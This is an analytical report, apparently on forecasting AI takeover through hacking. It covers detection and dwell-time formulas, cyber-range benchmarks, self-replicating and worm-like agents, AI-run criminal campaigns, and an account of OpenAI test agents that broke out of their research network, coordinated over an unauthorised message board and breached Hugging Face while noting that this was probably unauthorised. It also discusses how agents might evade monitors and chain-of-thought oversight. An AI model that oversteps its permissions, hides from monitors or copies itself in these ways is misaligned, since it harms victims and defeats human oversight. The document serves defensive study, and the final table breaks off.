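Time to detection runs from the intruder's first unauthorised action to the first alert or sighting. Dwell time lasts until responders remove the intruder. It can be much longer, because someone may see an alert and decide it doesn't matter.

Survival after eviction is the share of clean-ups after which the intruder still has access or regains it. The measure needs a time limit because almost any intruder might eventually find a new way in.

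A fourth measure is the success rate at a fixed detection rate. Owners can make their monitoring tools more sensitive, which catches more intruders but also produces more false alarms. A model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time against lax monitoring may be less capable than one that succeeds 30 per cent of the time against strict monitoring. Testers could make such results comparable by setting the defences to catch, say, one failed action in ten, then counting how often the model reaches its objective.

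### How a small chance of being caught adds up

Suppose an AI has to get through one stage of an intrusion, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If an attempt fails, defenders catch it with probability *d*, and that ends the whole campaign. If they miss it, the AI tries again. Each attempt therefore leads to success (probability *p*), a caught failure (probability (1 − *p*)*d*) or another try. Another try only postpones the result, so the chance of eventual success is the share of success among the two outcomes that end the stage:

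*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

The chance that an AI gets through five such stages is this figure raised to the fifth power.

| Chance that defenders catch a failure (*d*) | One stage, *p* = 0.3 | Five stages, *p* = 0.3 | Five stages, *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 0.1 | 81 per cent | 35 per cent | 72 per cent |
| 0.5 | 46 per cent | 2 per cent | 24 per cent |

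A cyber range without defenders tests only the conditions in the first row. Under those conditions, a clumsy model with enough time and money is as certain to finish as a skilled one; it just takes longer. If defenders have even a one-in-ten chance of catching each failure, the clumsy model's chance of finishing five stages drops from certainty to about a third. Zero Energy had no security team, so the Astra models' perfect record there doesn't show how they would do in the lower rows.

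The last column shows that a model can become harder to stop without becoming stealthier. If *d* stays at 0.5 and *p* doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance of finishing all five stages rises from 2 to 24 per cent, because defenders have fewer failures to catch.

In this formula, an alert that nobody acts on doesn't count as catching the intruder. If the tools flag 80 per cent of failures and staff act on a quarter of those alerts, *d* is 0.2. The formula also assumes that defenders never catch the intruder because of a successful action. If they are as likely to catch a success as a failure, the single-stage figures for *p* = 0.3 fall from 81 to 73 per cent and from 46 to 23 per cent. Defenders also tend to look harder after the first alert, which would make later stages more difficult.

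### AI agents in monitored networks

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes some of these defences in a two-part benchmark. In the first part, an AI agent looks for 110 flaws, 18 of them zero-days, in 15 real web applications. In the second, it gets the address of an entry point to a simulated company network and tries to take over as many machines as it can within 500 steps and two hours. The eight networks together contain 156 internal machines, of which 43 lie on a route the designers intended and 113 are decoys.

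Four of the eight networks require the agent to get around defences such as antivirus software. Some contain honeypots, which are fake services that attract intruders and reveal them. In some networks, another AI agent plays the defender and reacts to suspicious behaviour such as repeated failed logins. One network tests persistence by restarting some machines during the attack, so the agent loses access unless it has prepared a way back in.

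Liu and colleagues tested six models, each running in an agent program such as Codex, OpenAI's coding software. The table shows the average success rate over three runs without hints.

| Model | Web flaws | Internal network tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 per cent | 31.7 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5 per cent | 15.0 per cent |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4 per cent | 13.0 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2 per cent | 12.2 per cent |
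| GLM-5.1 | 8.2 per cent | 11.4 per cent |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0 per cent | 5.7 per cent |

GPT-5.5's results varied a good deal between runs. Its scores rise to 28.2 per cent on web flaws and 43.9 per cent on internal tasks if a task counts as solved when any of the three runs solved it. Detailed hints about where the weaknesses were raised its average scores to 33.0 and 46.3 per cent, respectively. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 internal-network trials, and its score excludes those trials.

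The agents were better at dealing with automatic defences than at avoiding attention. When antivirus software deleted a program an agent had planted, the agent could alter the program and quickly regain its foothold. But the agents repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. They also spent many steps probing machines that had no weakness to exploit. This only wastes time in a test range with no human defenders, but in a real company each probe might alert somebody.

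These scores count the machines an agent took over, so they can't be used to estimate *d*. The persistence test is also much easier than surviving a human response, because a restart clears a machine's memory but nobody is looking for the intruder. The models predate Astra, so the low success rates are out of date.

Models may have stayed noisy even after their scores improved. Of Irregular's three groups of single tasks, evasion was the only one where Astra barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 52 per cent against 51. Astra solved 20 of the 22 single tasks at least once and never failed in the other two groups, so both of the tasks it never solved must be evasion tasks. The group is small, and one comparison between two models from the same company doesn't establish a trend. How often defenders would catch Astra depends on the network and on who is watching it, so a score of 52 per cent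 doesn't mean they would catch it 48 per cent of the time. Still, the result suggests that a model can get better at breaking in without getting much better at hiding.

Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tested its models' hacking abilities, holds a similar view. He told ChinaTalk that models can now carry out a complete attack, though not very stealthily, and that they might do so stealthily in a year. If his timing is right, evasion scores should rise clearly during 2027. Another flat result from a model much better than Astra would be evidence against that timing.

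### Automated responders

An AI that works quickly and through the night puts human responders at a disadvantage, so defenders may want software that responds as quickly. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested whether such software helps. They built a network of 37 virtual machines and attacked it 134 times, for two hours each time. The attacker was an automated tool, not a language model. In one setting it took the fastest route to a particular machine, and in the other it explored more widely.

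The defender could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Nyberg and colleagues gave every machine a value and penalized the defender both for machines the attacker controlled and for disruption caused by the defender's own actions. One automated defender followed a fixed rule of acting on every alert. Two others learned in simulation, one of them with false alarms in its training. Five people with experience reading logs did the same job, three against the targeted attacker and two against the exploring one. The table gives the average penalties when simulated employees were also using the network, and lower is better.

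| Defender | Targeted attack: damage | Targeted attack: disruption | Exploring attack: damage | Exploring attack: disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 2,050 | 10,107 |
| Learned | 1,435 | 11,770 | 1,815 | 12,456 |
| Learned with false alarms | 1,655 | 4,157 | 3,032 | 5,565 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 1,806 | 1,069 |

All three automated defenders greatly reduced the damage, and the fixed rule cut it by about 80 per cent against the exploring attacker. But they shut down so many healthy machines that, against the targeted attacker, doing nothing led to less total harm, counting both damage and disruption, than using any of them. The two human defenders caused far less disruption because they were better at recognising false alarms. Against the exploring attacker, total harm was about a third as high with them as with the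 best automated defender, though two people are a very small sample.

A real company faces the same trade-off when it decides how sensitive its defences should be. It could raise *d* by disconnecting every machine that behaves oddly, but it would lose a lot of work to false alarms, so it accepts a lower *d*. This helps an intruder whose activity resembles ordinary work. However, a company that believed it was fighting an AI takeover would tolerate far more disruption than one that suspected a minor theft.

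In Nyberg and colleagues' study, the defenders did not control the attacker's first machine, so they could never remove the attacker completely. The study therefore tests containment and provides little evidence about eviction. The researchers consider their automated defenders far from practical use.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke through the controls on OpenAI's research network and then entered Hugging Face's network, facing real defenders in both. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a coordinated hack lasting several days. The three investigated it at OpenAI's offices for the research groups METR and Redwood Research. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13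 July. These agents were running in separate test environments and should not have been able to communicate.

Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), says the company recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access in several groups of servers in under 13 hours. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared related to the tests they were trying to solve.

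| | OpenAI, first period | OpenAI, second period | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents had | Administrator rights on a server that supplies software packages | Internet access, and later administrator rights | Production servers and credentials |
| Start | 26 June | 8 July | 11 July |
| First reported alert | 27 June | 19 July | During the intrusion |
| Containment | 5 July | 20 July | 13 July |
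| Approximate dwell time | 9 days | 12 days | 2.5 days |

#### Who noticed

In the first period, OpenAI detected the agents' activity quickly but responded slowly. A monitoring tool raised an alert within about a day of the agents becoming administrators. Responders traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, the hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI acted only after the agents had overloaded the server and caused an outage on 4 July. An internal team had already seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not understand how important this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

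Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an AI system that sorts through security records flagged the intrusion. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT services firm noze, adds that several security tools had produced signals during the attack. Nobody had connected them or rated them as serious enough. The agents did most of their work over a weekend, with 44 per cent of the recorded actions on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came on Monday, after the security team had cut their network access. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a forum user, skybrian, quotes Hugging Face's estimate that the agents had spent "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure".

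At first, neither company knew that OpenAI was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the breach had affected its own data. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that it had found on its side. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled credentials after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned of its responsibility from this reply.

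#### How they contained it

Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the credentials. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Its staff used AI to analyse the attack and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. The safeguards on commercial models blocked requests that contained real attack records, so the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. The analysis greatly improved their estimate of the breach's extent. noze reports that a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the staff recovered after decoding the agents' traffic.

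OpenAI's containment on 20 July was much more drastic than its first attempt. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages, and stopped the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI also began rebuilding the affected cluster and temporarily blocked all outgoing network access from that research environment. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

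#### What survived

The clean-up of 5 July removed the agents' administrator access and incidentally erased their message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had regained internet access and built a new board. OpenAI had started new agents inside the same network, and these found different flaws; no agents had hidden through the clean-up. The episode is therefore weak evidence that AI can survive eviction by a determined defender, but better evidence for scenarios such as Karnofsky's, in which the AI's developer keeps giving it a place to start from.

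The events of 19 July are closer to true persistence. Agents running on a different internal model found signing keys and tools that the earlier agents had left in a storage area, and used them to regain administrator access. The access had outlasted the agents that first gained it and passed to another model, without needing a hidden program to keep running. Responders who looked only for active intruders would have missed the stored keys and tools.

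Shutting down the model also took longer than one might expect. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had stopped all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version that was still receiving a little traffic. There is no indication that it was hiding, and a developer could more easily overlook a copy that was trying to avoid notice.

At Hugging Face, the eviction appears to have held. OpenAI's account includes no further access there after 13 July, although its agents kept running for another week. But the agents may have stopped trying. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that from 13 to 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network.

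#### What the dwell times mean

The agents were trying to pass a test and had no evident reason to stay at Hugging Face for months. They carried out thousands of actions a day, which a patient intruder would avoid. The two and a half days they lasted are therefore a poor estimate of how long an AI could last if it were trying to stay hidden. This also makes the case hard for either side to use as evidence in the dispute over what it proves about takeover.

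The longer stays at OpenAI are better evidence of weak monitoring by the company than of stealth by the agents. Saxe believes basic, well-known security practices would have stopped the incident, and OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. Unlike ordinary defenders, a developer can also read an AI's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons as it works. Some of the agents wrote that they were attacking an outside company and that this was probably unauthorised. A system that read such passages as they appeared and stopped the agent could have made *d* very high. OpenAI has since committed much more computing power to this kind of monitoring.

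That advantage would shrink if a model learned to leave its plans out of its chain of thought. OpenAI also tuned its monitors with knowledge of what the agents had done, so the monitors' success in a retrospective search doesn't show how well they would catch a new kind of attack. A useful test would plant violations that the monitor's builders had not seen and measure the share it stopped before any harm was done.

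### A prediction for the end of 2028

Skilled human spies can stay in a company's network for a long time if nobody notices them, so a long stay by an AI would not by itself distinguish a takeover scenario from the rival view that AI is an ordinary technology. In the proposed test, the testers therefore warn the defenders partway through. The AI gets an ordinary employee's login, because breaking in is a separate ability from keeping access.

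| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | 20 companies with at least 500 employees, drawn at random from volunteers that install security fixes within 30 days |
| Defender | The company's security staff and an outside response firm, with any AI tools they choose. On day 7 the testers tell them that there is an intruder. They may disconnect or rebuild any machine and reset every password |
| Starting access | The login of one ordinary employee |
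| Human help | None after the opening instruction |
| Budget | 37 days and $20,000 of computing per company |
| Success rate | At 5 or more of the 20 companies, the AI can open a new marker file on day 37, which is 30 days after the warning. Access that it has lost and regained counts |
| Date | 31 December 2028 |

The marker file must be new so that an old copy doesn't count as current access. With 20 companies, five successes would rule out a true success rate below about 9 per cent.

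No result described here comes close to this threshold. The agents at Hugging Face lasted two and a half days, and there is no sign that they kept any access after the company responded. The agents at OpenAI lasted longer and came back after a clean-up, but responders had not been looking for a hostile AI, and OpenAI itself started the agents that returned. So far there are no confirmed successes, and the evidence only loosely resembles the test.

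The illustrative probabilities below again start from a 10 per cent chance that the takeover story is true. For it to be true, an AI must be able to keep access against alert defenders before 2030.

| Outcome | Probability under the takeover story | Probability under the rival | 10 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more companies | 0.50 | 0.10 | about 36 per cent |
| 1 to 4 companies | 0.35 | 0.40 | about 9 per cent |
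| No companies | 0.15 | 0.50 | about 3 per cent |

Five or more successes at keeping access would make the takeover scenario much more probable than a successful break-in would, because people who hold the rival view also expect AI to get into networks, but they expect warned defenders to remove it. A sceptic should check how thoroughly the companies responded before accepting the result. If they refused to rebuild machines because they thought a test wasn't worth the cost and disruption, that would partly explain why the AI kept its access.

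If the AI failed everywhere, the timing of the evictions would show which part of the scenario is doubtful. Evictions before day 7 would mean that ordinary monitoring is enough to catch the AI. If most came after the warning, the AI could hide from people who weren't looking for it, so a scenario in which the victims never became suspicious could still work.

One to four successes would barely change the scenario's probability, but they would matter if the AI had many targets. If responders removed it from 18 of 20 companies, it could still maintain access by entering new networks faster than it lost old ones.

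## Spreading across many different networks

An AI that has broken into one company can't simply repeat the same actions at the next. The second company may not run the software that the first exploit targeted. If it manages logins through a cloud service and the first company used its own servers, the AI also needs a different way to gain administrator access. A factory has industrial controllers that an office doesn't. The AI therefore has to do much of the work again, even if the second network is no harder to attack than the first.

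Companies do share some weaknesses, and two worms of 2017 showed how far an attack can spread through one of them. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion of damage later that year, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). Both exploited the same Windows flaw, which Microsoft had fixed before either worm struck. The exploit did not work on machines with the fix, and a worm of this kind can't create a new one. Some worms carry several exploits, but their makers choose them in advance, so owners who have fixed all of those flaws are safe from that worm. WannaCry's reach is therefore evidence that many owners had neglected the same update, not that a worm can spread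 among machines with different weaknesses.

### A worm that writes its own attacks

An adaptive agent could examine each machine, find a flaw and write an attack to exploit it, rather than rely on a fixed list of attacks. Fixing one flaw would therefore not end the outbreak.

Guan and colleagues built a worm like this and released it 15 times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The machines ran many versions of Linux and Windows, and some imitated small internet-connected devices. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, such as a known software flaw or a default password. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. It started on one compromised machine with no information about the rest of the network.

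On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. In the longest chains, the copies went through seven generations. Only 44 per cent of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. Most of the failures happened because the model wrote faulty attack code, but other copies could try again. Three machines had flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. The worm looked up the published information about these flaws and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

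The worm could fail so many times and still spread because nobody was defending the network. If defenders had a one-in-ten chance of catching each failed attempt, and one catch exposed the whole worm, it would have about an 89 per cent chance of taking over any one machine uncaught, according to the detection formula for keeping access. Its chance of taking over 20 machines in a row uncaught would be only about 9 per cent.

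*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation, since Guan and colleagues deliberately left out stealth. The paper adds that defenders can still block the worm's paths by segmenting the network, isolating machines, revoking credentials and installing patches. All 33 machines also belonged to one fictional company. The experiment shows that a small model can adapt to different machines, but a takeover scenario needs an AI that can cross from one owner's network to another's.

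### The cost of an unfamiliar network

In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on many networks instead of one. They had AI agents attack real software flaws one at a time and record what each attack required and what access it gave. A second set of agents joined compatible flaws into chains of three, in which each break-in makes the next one possible. Jiang and colleagues kept a simulated network only if an agent with instructions for every flaw could complete the whole chain.

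The resulting benchmark, RangeBench, places each of 287 attack chains in four networks with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines, which gives 1,148 instances. Each model had one attempt of up to an hour at each instance, and the table gives the share of attempts that reached the final objective.

| Model | Entry address and objective only | Also a map of the network | Also the target services, their known flaws and the passwords needed |
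|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.4 per cent | 20.1 per cent | 55.7 per cent |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8 per cent | 14.9 per cent | 41.2 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.1 per cent | 11.7 per cent | 36.2 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5 per cent | 6.6 per cent | 23.5 per cent |

With full information, each model's success rate fell by about 10 percentage points between the smallest networks and the largest. Kimi K3's fell from 60.8 to 50.2 per cent. Extra machines mainly made attempts longer, raising the median length by 71 to 84 per cent. Removing the information about services and flaws reduced success far more, by about 35 points for Kimi K3. These models therefore had much more trouble working out what was vulnerable in a new network than ignoring irrelevant machines.

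An AI that attacks unfamiliar networks usually starts with about as much information as in the first column. It could do better by choosing only targets with a flaw it already knows, but then it would be limited much as an ordinary worm is. Even with full information, between 24.5 and 47 per cent of the attempts that got past the first machine failed later, so counting footholds overestimates how many networks an AI controls.

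These rates probably understate what a patient attacker could achieve by spending days on each target, and the table has no model as strong as Astra. The vulnerabilities in RangeBench come from 113 products, but its networks follow only five basic designs, each with one vulnerable machine in each of three layers. It provides little evidence about moving from an office network to a cloud account or a factory controller.

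### How many networks an AI can hold

If an AI breaks into new networks at a steady rate, the number it holds at any moment is given by a simple formula:

networks held at once = new compromises per day × average dwell time in days

An AI that enters 50 networks a day and keeps each for 10 days holds the 500 it entered in the last 10 days. Suppose a security company finds a pattern common to all these intrusions and sends its customers a detection signature, a rule that lets their software recognise the pattern. If that cuts the average dwell time to one day, the AI holds only 50 networks while still entering 50 a day. To get back to 500, it would have to enter 500 a day.

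Large campaigns are especially exposed to this, because each additional victim is another chance for somebody to discover the pattern, and one discovery helps all the other victims. An attacker can respond by changing its tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware. If so, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it no longer triggered an alert. This defeats signatures that match particular files, but it is less useful against signatures based on behaviour, because an AI that runs on stolen hardware still has to move a very large file there and keep the GPUs busy.

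The first formula assumes that something outside the compromised networks keeps launching attacks. If defenders shut that source down, the spread continues only if the compromised networks produce enough new ones themselves:

further compromises per network = new compromises per network per day × average dwell time in days

The number of compromised networks grows only if each one leads to more than one new one, on average, before eviction. Suppose each leads to 0.2 new ones a day. With a dwell time of 10 days, each leads to two more, and 100 networks become 3,200 after five generations if there are enough targets. If the dwell time is only one day, the original 100 lead to 20 more, those lead to 4, and the outbreak dies out after about 125 networks in total.

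The same signature therefore shrinks a campaign with an outside source by nine-tenths but ends one that has to sustain itself. In a takeover scenario, the second formula matters most after the developer has switched off the original AI. The rate of new compromises also falls as the easy targets run out. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, the worm's growth slowed as it reached the hardest machines to exploit.

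### AIs that copy themselves

To keep spreading, the AI also has to run on the machines it takes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier tests, which mostly measured parts of this ability separately. RepliBench, from 2025, covers obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on other computers and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of its 20 groups of tasks. This standard is generous because a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of single tries would meet it.

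Air and colleagues also cite figures from AISI, whose measure of self-replication rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

Their own experiment combined hacking and copying in one task. An agent had to break into a web server, find login details, copy a model and its supporting software onto the machine, and get the copy to answer questions. The next table excludes runs in which the model refused to take part, including 46 of GPT-5.4's 82 runs.

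| Attacking model | Release | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6 per cent) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16 per cent) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81 per cent) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33 per cent) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | – | 9 of 47 (19 per cent) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | – | 16 of 48 (33 per cent) |

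Only the open-weight models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed copies of Qwen3.5-122B instead. When Opus 4.6 succeeded, it therefore left behind a much weaker attacker, whose own success rate on the same server was 19 per cent.

In another test, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a server in the United States. The copy there broke into a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland broke into one in India. Each server had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers ended it there.

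This is good evidence that a copy can make another copy, but not that it can make more than one, because each copy had only one target. To average more than one new copy, a copy that succeeds against a third of suitable servers must find more than three of them before it is evicted. On the third server of a similar chain, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded only 6 per cent of the time, and at that rate a copy would need to find at least 17.

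Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs, which few machines on the internet have. In their tests, they gave the agents each target's address, and every server had a GPU, an easily exploited flaw, no defences, and login details stored where the agent could reach them.

Time is less of an obstacle. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 Mandiant report. A copy could make hundreds more in 10 days if it had enough targets. A copy might also be hard to notice at an AI company, where moving large models and running GPU servers are ordinary work.

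Guan and colleagues' worm partly avoided the shortage of GPUs because copies on ordinary machines sent their requests to a model running on a GPU elsewhere. In the main experiment, though, the researchers supplied the GPUs from a shared pool, so the spread didn't depend on stolen GPUs. In a separate test of whether the worm could use a GPU machine it had broken into, it set up its own model in 69 per cent of 32 attempts.

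The research group METR named this danger "rogue replication" in 2024. Air and colleagues describe METR's threat model as one of autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such agents wouldn't need to hack every computer they use. If they rented machines, a version of the second formula would still apply, in which each copy would have to earn enough to pay for more than one successor before somebody closed its account.

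Air and colleagues mention two further barriers for a rogue copy of a leading model. It would need to get its weights out of the developer's network and find much more hardware than a small open-weight model needs. So the models that can spread most easily are not the ones that hack best. That could change as small models improve, but developers may no longer test for it when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the thresholds for its ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category.

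### Campaigns with many victims

Criminals and spies already use AI against many organisations at once. These attackers supply the computers and choose the goal, so their campaigns provide more evidence about the first formula than about the second.

The best-known early case is GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught using its coding agent, Claude Code, in September 2025. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting networks to attacking them, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes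 claimed to have passwords that didn't work. The campaign might have achieved little without this human work, even though it was a small share of the effort.

Several campaigns in 2026 were larger or needed less human work. Anthropic also investigated GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates. *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who attacked online shops. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* describes BOSSAI, a set of agents run by one person. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* covers the Operation Snowball campaign.

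| Campaign | Targets attempted | Reported successes | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 organisations | A handful | Chose targets and approved each escalation |
| GTG-20006 | More than 20 organisations | Email from at least 8 | Set targets and refined the AI's instructions |
| GTG-10007 | About 50 organisations | At least 3 | Built the system and joined in some intrusions |
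| Online shops | More than 1,200 websites | More than 100 | Wrote instructions of under 100 Chinese characters |
| BOSSAI | Hundreds of organisations in 11 countries | Several, including 3 Thai universities | Passed work between 12 agents |
| Operation Snowball | A telecom company and 13 organisations it hosted | The telecom company, according to the agent's records | Set limits and checked progress |

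The attack on online shops gives the best estimate of how quickly one campaign can break in. It began on 25 September, and about three weeks later the agents had breached more than 100 sites, or roughly five a day. About 92 per cent of the attempts failed. A successful intrusion typically took 23 hours, and the campaign used about $5,000 of computing, or about $50 per success.

Breaching five websites a day means breaching fewer than five company networks a day, because a website can be separate from its company's network. SharkNinja, an appliance maker, said the hackers had reached only a separate site with product support information. The engine manufacturer Cummins said it was investigating a reported attack on a website run by an outside vendor. Reuters could not determine how much data the hackers took, and its story doesn't give how long they kept access to each site. If the average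 was 10 days, they held about 50 sites at once.

An attacker can reach many victims much faster through a shared supplier. Anthropic reports that an affiliate of the ShinyHunters criminal group broke into one software provider and extracted the data of about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. The differences between the customers' networks hardly mattered, because the customers had all stored their data with the provider. But stealing their data doesn't give an attacker control of their networks, and the provider may be able to shut the intruder out with a single clean-up.

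Attackers with AI also reuse what works. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, found a way into an AI company and tried it on about 30 others in four days, with small changes for each. The criminal was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed. The agent in Operation Snowball adapted more. When security software blocked one of its tools, it wrote a replacement, although Infosecurity Magazine cautions that the researchers may not have checked its claims with the victims.

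Two reports from November 2026 suggest that such attacks are becoming routine. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the country's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers' tools gave up stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces. Such traces would shorten the dwell time of an AI trying to remain in a network.

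Counts of targets and agents can be misleading. NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that one operation searched at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, which does not mean it broke into all of them. The known cases are also a skewed sample. Researchers discovered the shop attacks, BOSSAI and Operation Snowball because the operators had left their servers exposed. More careful attackers may have done better without being discovered, and unsuccessful ones may have given up unreported.

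None of these campaigns is known to have sustained itself. A person started each one and could stop it, and the AI ran on computers or accounts that someone had rented or stolen for it. The rival view also predicts such campaigns, so they barely support the takeover scenario.

### A prediction for the end of 2029

A useful prediction must exclude campaigns that depend on one update that victims failed to install, one supplier, or a person's continued funding. It should also count compromised networks after defenders have had time to share what they know. Nobody should test the prediction by attacking real companies, so only a real incident can show whether it is right.

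| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Separately owned organisations with at least 100 employees each. No more than 50 count if the AI entered them through the same flaw or supplier |
| Defender | Each organisation's usual staff and tools. Security companies published a way to detect the campaign at least 30 days before the count |
| Starting access | No login or machine inside any of the organisations |
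| Human help | None after the opening instruction. Nobody chooses targets, supplies passwords or provides more computing |
| Budget | $100,000 of computing at the start and up to a year. The AI has to obtain anything more by itself |
| Success rate | In at least one campaign, the AI controls a machine at 500 or more organisations on the same day, and two independent investigators confirm it |
| Date | 31 December 2029 |

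The closest estimate so far is about 50 websites, which the shop hacker would have held at once with a dwell time of 10 days. That is a tenth of the threshold, and the case doesn't meet the conditions on human help or published detection. If a published signature cut the dwell time to one day, an AI would have to enter 500 organisations a day to meet the threshold, about 100 times the shop hacker's rate. No one has measured whether an AI can use each compromised network to enter more than one other while defenders respond.

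The probabilities below are illustrative and again start from a 10 per cent chance that the takeover story is true. For the story to be true, AI must be able to spread in this way before 2030. Even then, the probability of a confirmed case by that date is only 0.4, because an AI with the ability might not use it openly, and investigators might be unable to rule out human help.

| Largest campaign that meets the other conditions | Probability under the takeover story | Probability under the rival | 10 per cent becomes |
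|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or more organisations | 0.40 | 0.05 | about 47 per cent |
| 50 to 499 organisations | 0.30 | 0.25 | about 12 per cent |
| Fewer than 50, or no such campaign | 0.30 | 0.70 | about 5 per cent |

Reaching 500 would be strong evidence because, under the rival view, defenders should recover once they know what to look for. It would matter most for scenarios that need worldwide reach, such as the later part of Karnofsky's.

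A campaign that peaked at between 50 and 499 networks would hardly change the odds, but its history would show what limited the AI's spread. The limit would be dwell time if the AI lost networks within a day of the signature being published. If it kept its networks but rarely found new ones, it would have been limited by the supply of targets it knew how to attack.

If no campaign reached 50, stories of worldwide spread would become less likely, though a well-hidden campaign could have gone undetected. The result would be weak evidence about Sable, which could get its GPUs from a few companies. Researchers could learn more without waiting for an incident by linking 20 separately designed cyber ranges, each with its own defenders, and releasing an AI in one. They would then switch off the original copy and count how many more ranges the AI broke into from each compromised range before that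 range's defenders removed it.

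## What current evaluations leave unmeasured

A hacking test overestimates the danger if it is easier than a real attack, and underestimates it if the model held back or could have done better with more time or better tools. Most tests have both kinds of fault, so a forecaster needs a rough idea of how large each error is before relying on a score.

Researchers have measured a few of these errors by rerunning tests under different conditions. The token-budget figures in the next table come from AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The others come from RangeBench, ExploitGym and the exploit-writing experiments by Kang and colleagues.

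| What researchers changed | Before | After | How the "before" setting misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
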